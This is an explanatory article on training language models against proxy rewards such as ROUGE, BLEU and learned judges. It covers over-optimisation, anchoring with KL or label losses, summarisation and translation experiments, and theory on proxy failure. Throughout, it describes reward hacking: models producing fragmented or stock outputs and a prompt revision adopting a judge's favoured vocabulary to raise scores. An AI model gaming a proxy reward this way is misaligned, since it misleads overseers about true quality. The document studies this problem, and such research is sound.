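# Training a model on a proxy reward without reference labels: what happens to unmeasured quality, and how strongly to anchor

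## What does it mean to train on a reward without the reference labels?

A language model can learn a task from examples, from a score, or from both. With examples, people write or approve good outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. With a score, the model generates its own outputs, an automatic rule or a second model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training on a reward without the reference labels means using only the score. A known risk is that the score can rise while qualities it doesn't measure get worse. Designers therefore often add an anchor, a term in the training objective that keeps the model close to known good behaviour, and must decide how much weight to give it.

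The running example is a news summariser. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained one on 287,113 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each with a human-written summary. Those summaries are the reference labels, or gold labels, which are outputs that people wrote or approved for given inputs. The automatic score is ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a generated summary shares with the human one. Readers want a summary that is accurate, readable and complete. That is the true quality, and ROUGE is a proxy reward, a number that stands in for it during training.

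### Imitating a label and chasing a score

A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each input. Here, π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces summary y for article x. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Cross-entropy training on the labels, also called supervised fine-tuning or behaviour cloning, raises the probability that the policy gives to the exact summary a person wrote. The policy gives each token in that summary a probability, based on the article and the preceding tokens, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one with probability 0.9 adds only 0.11.

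Reward training needs a different method because ROUGE has no usable gradient, which means a change in the score can't be traced back through the chosen words to the model's parameters. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, solved this with REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy samples a summary, the metric scores it, and the update changes the summary's probability according to the score. Paulus and colleagues used a variant that compares two summaries of the same article, one sampled at random from the policy and one built by taking the most likely token at each step. Suppose the sampled summary scores 0.42 and the other 0.36. The update then makes every token of the sampled summary more likely, because the score doesn't show which words caused the difference. If the sampled summary had scored lower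 than the other, the update would have made it less likely.

It is hard to start this kind of training from an untrained model, because a random policy would almost never produce a good output. Ranzato and colleagues give figures of about 10,000 words for the vocabulary and 10 to 30 words for sentence length, which allow between 10^40 and 10^120 possible outputs. Reward training therefore normally begins from a model that already writes tolerably, often one first trained on labels.

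### One objective, two anchors

A single objective covers the cases that matter here. Training seeks the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\big[-\log \pi(y^*\mid x)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the expected proxy reward r over the policy's own outputs. The second term, the label anchor, is the cross-entropy on the reference labels y*, weighted by λ. The third term, the model anchor, penalizes distance from the reference model π_ref, a fixed earlier model, and is weighted by β. Anchor strength is the size of λ or β relative to the reward.

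The distance in the third term is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Take an article with only two possible summaries, a plain one and a sensational one. The reference model writes the plain one with probability 0.9 and the sensational one with probability 0.1. After some reward training the policy writes each half the time. The reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own outputs, is

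0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

The forward KL averages over the reference outputs instead: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. Both KLs are zero when the two distributions agree, but they can differ greatly when the policy moves far from the reference. If the policy never produces the plain summary, the reverse KL reaches only ln 10, about 2.30, while the forward KL becomes infinite.

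The objective above uses reverse KL for the model anchor, while the label anchor uses forward KL. Lambert (2026) shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that cross-entropy on the labels equals the forward KL from the label distribution to the policy, plus a constant that training cannot change.

Suppose the plain summary gets a proxy reward of 0.4 and the sensational one gets 0.6. Moving from 10% to 50% sensational summaries raises the expected reward by 0.08. With β = 0.1, the penalty for that move is 0.05, so it is a net gain. Moving from 10% to 99% would raise the reward by 0.18 but add a penalty of 0.22, so it is a net loss. With β = 0.2, the penalty for moving to 50% is 0.10, which already exceeds the gain. With no anchor, the expected reward keeps rising until every summary is sensational.

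Setting λ = 0 removes the only term that contains the human text. Training then no longer directly encourages the things the writers did well that the reward does not score, such as their tone or their care with facts. Setting β = 0 removes the penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then no longer refers to the base model, which can lead to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. With both weights at zero, two policies with the same expected reward score equally under the objective, even if they write very differently.

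Published systems usually keep one anchor or the other. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) states the objective for a summariser with only the reward and the β term. Paulus and colleagues mixed the reward loss with cross-entropy, at weights γ and 1 − γ, which corresponds to λ = (1 − γ)/γ and β = 0. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, start from the same combination and show that its gradient splits into a reward part, computed on the policy's own samples, and an imitation part, computed on the demonstrations. In work on models that control robots, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two anchors. One run uses a forward KL penalty towards a frozen fine-tuned model, and another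 uses an imitation loss on the data used to fine-tune that model.

Training without the label anchor can still depend on labels. A ROUGE reward compares each sampled summary with the human one, so the reference text still affects the score at λ = 0. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) replaced ROUGE with a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two summaries people prefer, and had no cross-entropy term in the reward stage. But its policy started from a model fine-tuned on human summaries, and the same model served as π_ref, so the β penalty indirectly kept the policy near the labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) went further with a first version, R1-Zero, a reasoning model that skipped fine-tuning on demonstrations. Its training set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the anchor moved too.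 The reward still checked final answers against known correct ones, but the reasoning that led to those answers had no labels.

### Why people drop the labels

The most obvious reason to train without reference labels is their cost. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) paid freelance writers $4 an article for summaries that took 12 to 15 minutes each. At that rate, new summaries for the 287,113 articles in the running case would cost about $1.15 million and take at least 57,000 hours. An automatic score needs only computing time to grade new outputs. But the saving shrinks when the score itself has to come from people. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 human comparisons along with their models, and *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023) lists the expense of gathering preferences among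 the method's limits.

Because good labels are expensive, large datasets tend to contain cheap ones, and a model that imitates them picks up their faults. The summaries in the CNN and Daily Mail dataset began as bullet-point highlights published with articles on the two outlets' websites. In XSUM, a similar dataset of BBC articles, the "summary" is the bold text at the top of the article. Zhang and colleagues had people rate these references, and most automatic systems scored higher than the references did. Raters judged only 37% of the XSUM references faithful to their articles, compared with 97% of the summaries from an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. When the researchers put five XSUM references into that model's prompt as examples, the share of its summaries judged faithful fell to 77%.

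The DeepSeek-R1 paper makes a stronger claim, that even sound human examples cap what a model can achieve, because imitation rules out better ways of reasoning that no person would have written down. The evidence from summarisation supports only part of this. In Zhang and colleagues' study, freelancers wrote far better summaries than the dataset references, and raters liked them about as much as the model's. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) cites a comparison less favourable to freelancers, in which readers preferred model-written summaries up to 84% of the time. Bad labels certainly hold a summariser back, but the effect of good labels depends on how capable the model already is.

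Even an excellent label is only one of many good answers. Paulus and colleagues note that a writer can paraphrase or reorder a summary in many valid ways, and cross-entropy rewards only the version in the label. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) show formally in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that imitation maximises a lower bound on expected reward when the label earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. That reward suits some tasks with a single right answer, but in summarisation it would give every paraphrase of the label a 0. People also disagree about which summary is best. When Zhang and colleagues' annotators chose between human and model summaries, their agreement was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

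The last reason to train on a reward is that imitation optimizes something other than what the model is judged on. Ranzato and colleagues observed that researchers trained models to predict the next word, then judged whole outputs with ROUGE or BLEU, its counterpart in translation. They also described exposure bias: during training the model always continues from the correct preceding words, but in use it continues from its own, so early mistakes lead to contexts it never saw in training. Stiennon and colleagues add that cross-entropy does not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. If the label says that a council "approved" a budget, the loss is the same whether the model puts probability on "passed" or on "rejected". A reward can in principle tell these apart, and people did prefer the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' reward-trained models to the human references. But ROUGE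 would also treat "passed" and "rejected" alike, so a reward fixes the problem only if it measures what imitation misses.

### Over-optimisation is not overfitting

Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still means better true quality. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, identifies it by a rise in expected proxy reward and a fall in expected true reward from one training step to the next.

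Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples, so the same measure improves on the training data and declines on held-out data. An over-optimised model does get better at the proxy, possibly even on inputs it has never seen, but the proxy is the wrong quantity. For the summariser, the usual precaution of computing ROUGE on unseen articles would therefore catch overfitting but miss over-optimisation. Adding more articles would not help either if they were scored the same way.

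*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows the two gaps in one run. It trained a model on medical prompts against rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer), then tested it on health questions from outside the training distribution. It tracked the proxy score and a "gold" score, an experimental stand-in for true quality that is unrelated to gold labels. On the new questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the reward on the training prompts was 98.0%, the proxy score on the new questions was about 68.5%, and the gold score was 28.2%. Overfitting or harder questions could explain the roughly 30-point drop from the training reward to the proxy score on new questions. The remaining 40 points are the difference between the proxy and gold scores for the same answers, so a held-out set graded only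 by the proxy would not reveal them.

In a legal setting, *Better Call Reward* (2026) found that reward training cut a model's accuracy on 320 held-out examples by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The legal style did carry over to these examples, where answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

A proxy reward can omit a quality or measure it badly, and Wahi's account of proxy error includes both. A test suite for computer code omits a quality if it checks the output but not how much memory the program uses. Wahi reports a case of bad measurement, in which an automated revision of a prompt adopted the vocabulary that a judge model favoured. The judge's pass rate for the system's rationales rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Strictly,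 only an omitted quality is unmeasured. The reward does not directly affect an omitted quality, which may survive or may suffer as a side effect. A badly measured quality is at greater risk, because training actively favours outputs whose quality the proxy overestimates.

ROUGE has no component for readability, and how well it tracks accuracy depends on the references. Zhang and colleagues ranked systems by ROUGE and by human ratings. The two rankings agreed fairly well on relevance for the CNN and Daily Mail articles (a rank correlation of 0.72), but were negatively correlated on faithfulness for XSUM (−0.27), where the references were often unfaithful.

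An imperfect proxy is not always harmful. Wahi notes that a score equal to the true reward plus a constant is wrong about every output but still ranks them all correctly, so selecting the highest-scoring outputs cannot systematically lower quality. Harm arises when the errors favour particular outputs and the policy can produce them.

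## What happened when early translation and summarisation systems dropped the labels?

Between 2015 and 2020, several groups trained translation, summarisation and question-writing models directly on automatic scores. The models were small by present standards. They had usually been trained on labels first, so dropping the labels meant removing the cross-entropy loss from a second stage of training. The usual scores, ROUGE and BLEU, were still computed against human references.

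### Three versions of one summariser

Paulus and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained their news summariser on labels alone, then trained two copies of it further, one on the reward alone and one on a mixture of the reward and the label loss. The reward was ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's summary and the reference summary, with gaps allowed. They also reported ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, which count shared words and shared word pairs. For 100 test articles, five people scored each summary from 1 to 10 on readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article), without knowing which system had written it.

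| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the worst human ratings. Readability, which ROUGE does not measure, fell far more than relevance. The mixture kept about 40% of the reward-only model's ROUGE-L gain over the labels-only model, and raters put it slightly above the labels-only model for both readability and relevance. A second dataset, from the New York Times, had no human ratings, but adding the label loss there lowered ROUGE-L by less than 0.2 points.

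One of the articles was about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The reward-only summary opened with two sound sentences, largely copied from the article, and then broke into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Its ROUGE-1 score was 50.00, against 41.58 for the labels-only summary and 44.00 for the mixture. Paulus and colleagues found that this model's most common readability fault was short, truncated sentences towards the end of its summaries. When they used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

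The mixture's summary of the same article was readable but wrong. It described Button as someone's team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", whereas the article compared Lewis Hamilton with his team-mate over the previous 11 races. Raters did not score factual accuracy separately, so the experiment does not show whether the label loss protected it.

The paper's abstract reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and better human ratings, but no single model achieved both. The reward-only model got that score, and the mixture got the better ratings.

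### How much did the labels weigh in the mixture?

Paulus and colleagues set γ, the weight on the reward loss, to 0.9984, which left 0.0016 for the label loss. In the notation used earlier, λ is also about 0.0016. The two losses are on different scales, and Paulus and colleagues describe γ as a correction for the difference, so the small weight on the label loss does not necessarily mean that the labels hardly mattered.

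By a rough calculation, even this small λ could hold the policy quite firmly. ROUGE runs from 0 to 1, while the label loss is summed over the tokens of a summary, which had 53 on average. If reward training halved the probability the model gave to each token of an average label, the label loss would rise by 53 × 0.69 ≈ 37. Multiplied by λ, that is a penalty of about 0.06, which is larger than the reward-only model's entire ROUGE-L gain of 0.036.

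The experiment doesn't show which weight is best, because Paulus and colleagues reported only one mixture. They also tested only one small model and gave no margins of error for the ratings. The 2.58-point fall in readability is still large enough to take seriously, but the mixture's lead of about 0.3 points over labels alone is much less certain.

### Translation scores that raters did not notice

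A year earlier, Google tried a similar mixture in translation. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, first trained on labels until the model stopped improving, then maximised the expected reward plus the label log-likelihood weighted by λ = 0.017. Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, their reward was a variant that counts matching sequences of one to four tokens. Their results show what a reward adds to an anchored model, but they had no reward-only version to show what happens without the anchor.

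Reward training raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French but barely changed it for English to German (24.67 to 24.60). Wu and colleagues then combined eight English–French models and asked people to rate 500 translations from 0 to 6. With reward training, BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, while the average rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. Human translations scored 4.82, so there was still room to improve. The researchers offered three possible reasons why ratings did not rise: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was too small for people to notice, or BLEU did not match what raters value. They left reward training out of their experiments on Google's production data.

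Wu and colleagues' results also show that the effect of the training loss can be confused with the effect of decoding, the procedure that picks an output from the model's probabilities. They added two corrections to the decoder, one for its bias toward short translations and one for skipped source words. On development data, reward training raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0 with the plain decoder but only from 31.4 to 32.2 with the corrected one, so about half of the apparent benefit was available without reward training.

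The summarisation experiment has a similar complication. At test time, Paulus and colleagues stopped all their models from using the same three-word sequence twice. A model that tends to repeat itself would trigger this rule more often and have to continue with a less likely word. Some of the reward-only model's fragments may therefore come from the rule rather than from training, but there were no ratings without the rule to check this.

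An earlier translation system did drop the label loss and still improved. In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) started from a label-trained model, sampled up to 100 candidate translations of each sentence, and shifted probability towards those with higher BLEU. They reported significant gains over label training on three language pairs. However, they always included the human translation among the candidates, and it had the highest possible score, so training still pushed the model towards the label without a separate label term.

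Much later, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used the same general method to fine-tune translation models on six metrics, one at a time. Most of the runs were stable. The worst failures came with two neural-network metrics, including BLEURT, which scores a translation by comparing its meaning with a reference. When they trained an English–German model on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% and its BLEU score fell to zero. Two nearly identical German sentences praising a hotel's location and staff made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations, regardless of the source text. BLEURT gave one of these sentences 0.87 even when the reference was "123". The training data contained many hotel reviews, which made these sentences easy for the model to produce. To remedy this, Yan and colleagues added the label loss back or combined several metrics.

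Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *No Metrics Are Perfect*, found the same dependence on the metric in a model that writes stories about photographs. With ROUGE-L as the reward, the model's ROUGE-L score rose from 29.7 to 33.8, but its score on a version of BLEU that counts four-word matches fell from 13.7 to 0. The stories became strings such as "we the was a . and to the". With BLEU as the reward, the automatic scores barely changed.

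The automatic scores also barely moved after training on CIDEr, another metric based on word overlap, but this time people noticed a difference. Wang and colleagues showed judges a machine story beside a human one and asked which was human. Judges chose the machine's story 22.4% of the time before training on CIDEr and 13.8% afterwards.

### A better reward for summaries

If ROUGE was the problem, a better reward might reduce the need for an anchor. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) first compared ROUGE-L with the ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected, and found rank correlations of only 0.13 for readability and 0.18 for relevance. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) also reports low correlations with human judgement for every metric it compared. Both studies looked at individual summaries,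 which is the level that matters in training because the reward scores outputs one at a time. A metric can rank whole systems fairly well and still be poor at identifying the better of two summaries.

To build their reward, Scialom and colleagues blanked out a name in a sentence from the article and had a question-answering model fill the gap using only the summary. A good summary should let the model answer correctly with high confidence. The model's confidence had a correlation of 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance. The final reward combined this confidence with answer accuracy and ROUGE-L, using weights fitted to human ratings.

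Three people then rated summaries of 50 articles. The labels-only model scored 7.07 for readability and 5.82 for relevance. Training with ROUGE cut these to 2.14 and 5.48, an even sharper fall in readability than Paulus and colleagues had seen. Compared with the labels-only model, training with the new reward raised relevance to 6.21 and hardly changed readability, which was 6.96.

With the new reward, Scialom and colleagues found that a mixing weight of γ = 0.5 worked better than 0.9984. By their formula, this change raises λ from 0.0016 to 1, which gives the labels about 600 times as much weight relative to the reward. They interpreted it the other way, as a sign that they no longer needed the label loss to keep summaries readable. They do not state γ for the ROUGE run, so the gap between 2.14 and 6.96 could come from the better reward, a stronger anchor, or both.

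Another of their experiments came closer to doing without labels. Half of the training articles had no reference summary, so the model could learn from them only through the question-answering scores. When those articles came from the dataset's validation set, relevance rose to 6.75 and readability slipped to 6.40. When they came from the test set, relevance was 6.80 and readability 6.89. A reward that needs no reference could therefore replace some of the labels with little loss of quality, though the other half of the data still had them.

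### Question writing, where the labels stayed

Keeping the label loss did not always prevent the damage in question generation, where a model reads a passage and writes a question about it. *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models* (Hosking and Riedel, 2019) kept the label loss and added two rewards, one for how predictable the question was under a language model and one for how well a question-answering system could answer it. Three workers rated 300 questions from 1 to 5. Fluency fell from 3.34 to 3.05 and relevance from 3.12 to 2.75, although the language-model and question-answering scores had both improved.

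Each reward used alone produced a different kind of bad question. For a passage on the founders of the United Methodist Church, the question-answering reward led to "who in anglicans ?", which does little more than indicate where the answer is in the text. The language-model reward led to one stock phrase repeated over and over. Hosking and Riedel found that the automatic scores could identify the very worst questions but could not separate mediocre ones from good ones. Such a score may be useful for filtering out bad outputs but still be a poor training reward.

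In *Ask to Learn*, Scialom and Staiano (2019) also combined a reward with the label loss, to train a model to ask questions whose answers lie outside the text it has read. Raters found the reward-trained model's questions slightly more relevant (2.65 against 2.54 out of 5) and slightly less sound in meaning (3.09 against 3.21). With three raters and 50 samples, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

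Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, trained the same question-generation model on different rewards and kept the label loss throughout. One reward came from a classifier trained to tell real questions about a document from altered or mismatched ones. It raised human ratings for fluency, relevance and answerability. Another reward was a question-answering model's confidence that it had found an answer. Training raised this confidence, but the share of questions that people judged answerable fell from 0.67 to 0.46. Questions asking "what year" rose from 11.2% to 45.0% of the output, apparently because the question-answering model had seen many questions about dates and was confident about them.

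Xie and colleagues then trained on these two rewards and a third for fluency. They gave the label loss the same weight as the answerability reward, but human raters still scored the resulting model's answerability at 0.53, below the 0.67 of the model trained only on labels. The reward that helped had scores that matched human ratings most closely, so they recommend checking that match before training on a reward.

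## Why do qualities outside the reward get worse?

Training on ROUGE made news summaries less readable, and training on a question-answering model's confidence led to fewer questions that people could answer. Neither reward directly penalised the quality that got worse. Theoretical work offers two explanations. A measured and an unmeasured quality may draw on the same limited resource, so increasing one reduces the other. Or the reward may overrate some poor outputs, which training then makes more likely.

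### Two qualities on one budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models competition for a resource. The state of the world is a list of attributes, each a number for something people value. For a summary, these might be coverage, readability and accuracy. True utility U rises with every attribute. A cost function C also rises strictly with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are feasible, so once C reaches 0, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The proxy rises with some attributes and ignores the rest, and the optimiser eventually pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

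By their Theorem 1, if this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the budget. Using that budget to increase an attribute in the proxy would raise the proxy's value, so the process could not have settled there.

Suppose two attributes, a and b, share a budget of 10. True quality is √a + √b, so each attribute has diminishing returns. The proxy is √a alone.

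| a | b | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.15 | 3.46 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At the start, a is scarce, and a small transfer from b to a adds three times as much quality as it removes. At (5, 5), the gain and the loss are equal. After that, each transfer removes more quality than it adds, but the proxy keeps rising because it includes only the gain.

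The final transfer, from 0.1 to 0, raises the proxy by 0.016 and lowers true quality by 0.30. Near the proxy's maximum, then, accepting a slightly lower reward can preserve a lot of quality. If real tasks behave the same way, an anchor may lower the reward only slightly. In Paulus and colleagues' New York Times result, the label loss barely lowered ROUGE-L, which is compatible with this.

In the example the damage stops at 3.16 because b cannot go below zero. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the damage has no such limit. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and have utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded) when the attributes' minimum values are ignored. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. This condition holds if and only if, for every u, every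 continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits an attribute, and every omitted attribute, a low enough minimum for that attribute guarantees that optimisation ends with utility no higher than u.

The main step of the proof resembles the argument for Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that, among the feasible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy value. From that state, the optimiser can lower an omitted attribute to raise a counted one, provided the omitted attribute has room to fall. This raises the proxy above its maximum for states with utility of at least u, so an optimiser that keeps raising the proxy must eventually push utility below u.

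Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The proxy counts two of the four. Utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell, whichever two the proxy counted.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that the compactness condition is too weak because it shows only what would happen if an attribute could fall far enough. In the budget example, a model that starts at (2, 2) leaves most of the budget unused and has a true quality of 2.83. Maximising the proxy moves it to (10, 0) and raises its quality to 3.16. Neth also argues that the condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. Quality on a scale from 1 to 10 has such a bound, yet it can still fall as the proxy rises.

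Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute start above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum be worse than the starting state. Theorem 1 then implies that optimising the proxy eventually does harm. The start at (1, 9) meets this condition, but the start at (2, 2) does not. By the same logic, a model that already writes well has more to lose from reward training than one that writes badly. Neth also stresses that these are long-run results, so they don't establish how soon the harm arrives.

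### What happens without the shared budget

If a and b instead have separate limits of 10 each, the optimiser starts from (1, 9) and raises a to 10. Lowering b no longer makes room for a, so the proof of Theorem 1 no longer applies and b can stay at 9. True quality then rises from 4.00 to 6.16. But the proxy is just as high at (10, 0), so the objective doesn't prevent b from falling.

A language model does have one budget that always binds, because the probabilities of its possible outputs must sum to 1. Making some summaries more likely makes others less likely. Whether readability falls depends on which summaries gain. Suppose training for a time t multiplies the probability of each output y by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward r(y), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The average of any other quality q then changes at the rate

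$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[q]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(r,q).$$

Readability improves if high-reward outputs also tend to be more readable, even though the reward never measures it, and declines if they tend to be less readable. This covariance between reward and readability can change sign during training because it depends on the outputs that the policy currently produces. Among clumsy summaries, those that share more words with the reference may also be better written. Once most summaries contain the obvious words, further reward gains may come from adding fragments that make the summaries harder to read.

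### Paying workers for what the employer can measure

Economists studied this problem long before it came up in language models. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their leading example is paying teachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills being tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

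The effect depends on how the tasks interact. As *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines the terms, two tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, when the employer can measure basic skills perfectly and higher-order thinking not at all, and the teacher works on both, the best bonus rate for basic skills is

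$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. The C terms are second derivatives of the teacher's cost of effort, and their ratio is the amount of higher-order teaching that each extra unit of basic-skills teaching displaces. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. The best rate is 0.5 if each extra unit displaces half a unit, and zero if it displaces a full unit. If the tasks are complements and each extra unit adds half a unit of higher-order teaching, the best rate is 1.5.

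So when tasks compete, the remedy is to weaken the incentive on the measured one, or sometimes to remove it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a home-remodelling contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose courtesy and attention to detail cannot. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, a fixed wage is the best linear contract, even when the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. This result assumes people willingly do some work without a bonus.

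In place of such willingness, a policy has the behaviour it started with and any anchor in the objective. Without an anchor, multiplying every reward by 0.1 may slow training but doesn't change which policy is best. The counterpart of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to weaken the reward relative to an anchor, by raising λ or β, or to stop training early.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the 1991 model to AI. They assume that an AI agent divides a finite amount of effort among many dimensions of quality, only some of which are evaluated. They conclude that any optimised agent will put too little effort into the unevaluated dimensions, whatever the training method.

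The conclusion depends heavily on the budget assumption, which Wang and Huang justify by noting that all computation is finite. But this doesn't show that accuracy and tone, for instance, draw on the same computation, or that a model has none to spare. Their result also compares the agent's effort with an ideal allocation, not with its effort before training, so an agent can put less than the ideal effort into a quality and still have improved at it.

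### When the highest score is a mistake

A reward can also mislead without any competition between attributes. Training favours outputs with high scores, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the reward overrates it. The harder the search for high scores, the more overrated outputs it finds. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a bound on the resulting loss. Let f be the true value of a choice x and f̂ its proxy value. Let x* be the truly best choice and x̂* the one with the highest proxy value. Then

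$$f(x^*)-f(\hat{x}^*)\;\le\;\inf_{x}\Big([f(x^*)-f(x)]+[f(x)-\hat f(x)]\Big)+\sup_{x}\Big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\Big).$$

The left side is the regret, the quality lost by trusting the proxy. The first term on the right is small if at least one good choice gets a reasonable score. The last term is the largest overestimate on any choice, so one bad mistake can make it large.

If three summaries have true qualities of 8, 7 and 3, and the reward scores them 7.5, 7 and 9, the third is chosen and the regret is 5. The largest overestimate is 6 and the first term of the bound is 8 − 9 = −1, so the bound is also exactly 5. If the reward instead scored the second and third summaries correctly but underrated the best one by 6 points, the second would be chosen and the regret would be only 1. In this example, the overestimate does far more harm than an underestimate of the same size.

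Even when scoring errors average zero, the highest-scoring output tends to be overestimated. If ten equally good summaries get scores with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is on average 1.54 too high. With 100 summaries, it is about 2.51 too high. This is called the optimizer's curse. It does no harm here because the summaries are equally good. If quality varied but the errors were still normal and unrelated to it, a higher score would still indicate better expected quality, though the gain would be smaller than the scores suggest. True quality falls only if large overestimates are concentrated on poor outputs or the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are unusually common.

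Buckman and colleagues argue that in real tasks, a search across all policies is likely to pick one that is both overrated and bad, because there are far more bad policies than good ones and limited data leaves the value of most of them uncertain. The stock hotel-review sentences that Yan and colleagues' translation model learned from BLEURT are an example.

This gives a reason to anchor that doesn't depend on a shared budget. Even nearly unlimited data from an expert provides little information about policies that behave differently, so the largest overestimate can stay large. Buckman and colleagues recommend pessimism, or marking down choices whose value is uncertain given the data. One version penalises distance from the behaviour that produced the data, much as a model anchor does. However, a strong enough penalty turns this method into plain imitation, and the method may miss the best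 policy even with unlimited data.

### How accurate does a proxy need to be?

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) asked in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* which guarantees about a proxy would rule out disaster. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it harder and harder drives expected human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting distribution and optimisation method.

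Their simplest model has finitely many states, with values from 0 to 1. If people rate no state as a perfect 1 and do not value all states equally, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can be catastrophic, because it can give the worst state the highest score. In their railway example, a controller sets two switches, and people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. If a proxy matches the first three values but gives the crash 1.0, maximising it causes a crash.

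The requirement is less strict when there are more perfect states. If people's values take at least three levels, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. By analogy, a task with many fully acceptable answers should tolerate more scoring errors than a task with few. In a continuous world, however, no level of average accuracy is enough. A catastrophic proxy can meet any limit on how often and by how much it disagrees with human values if its high scores form a narrow spike at the worst state.

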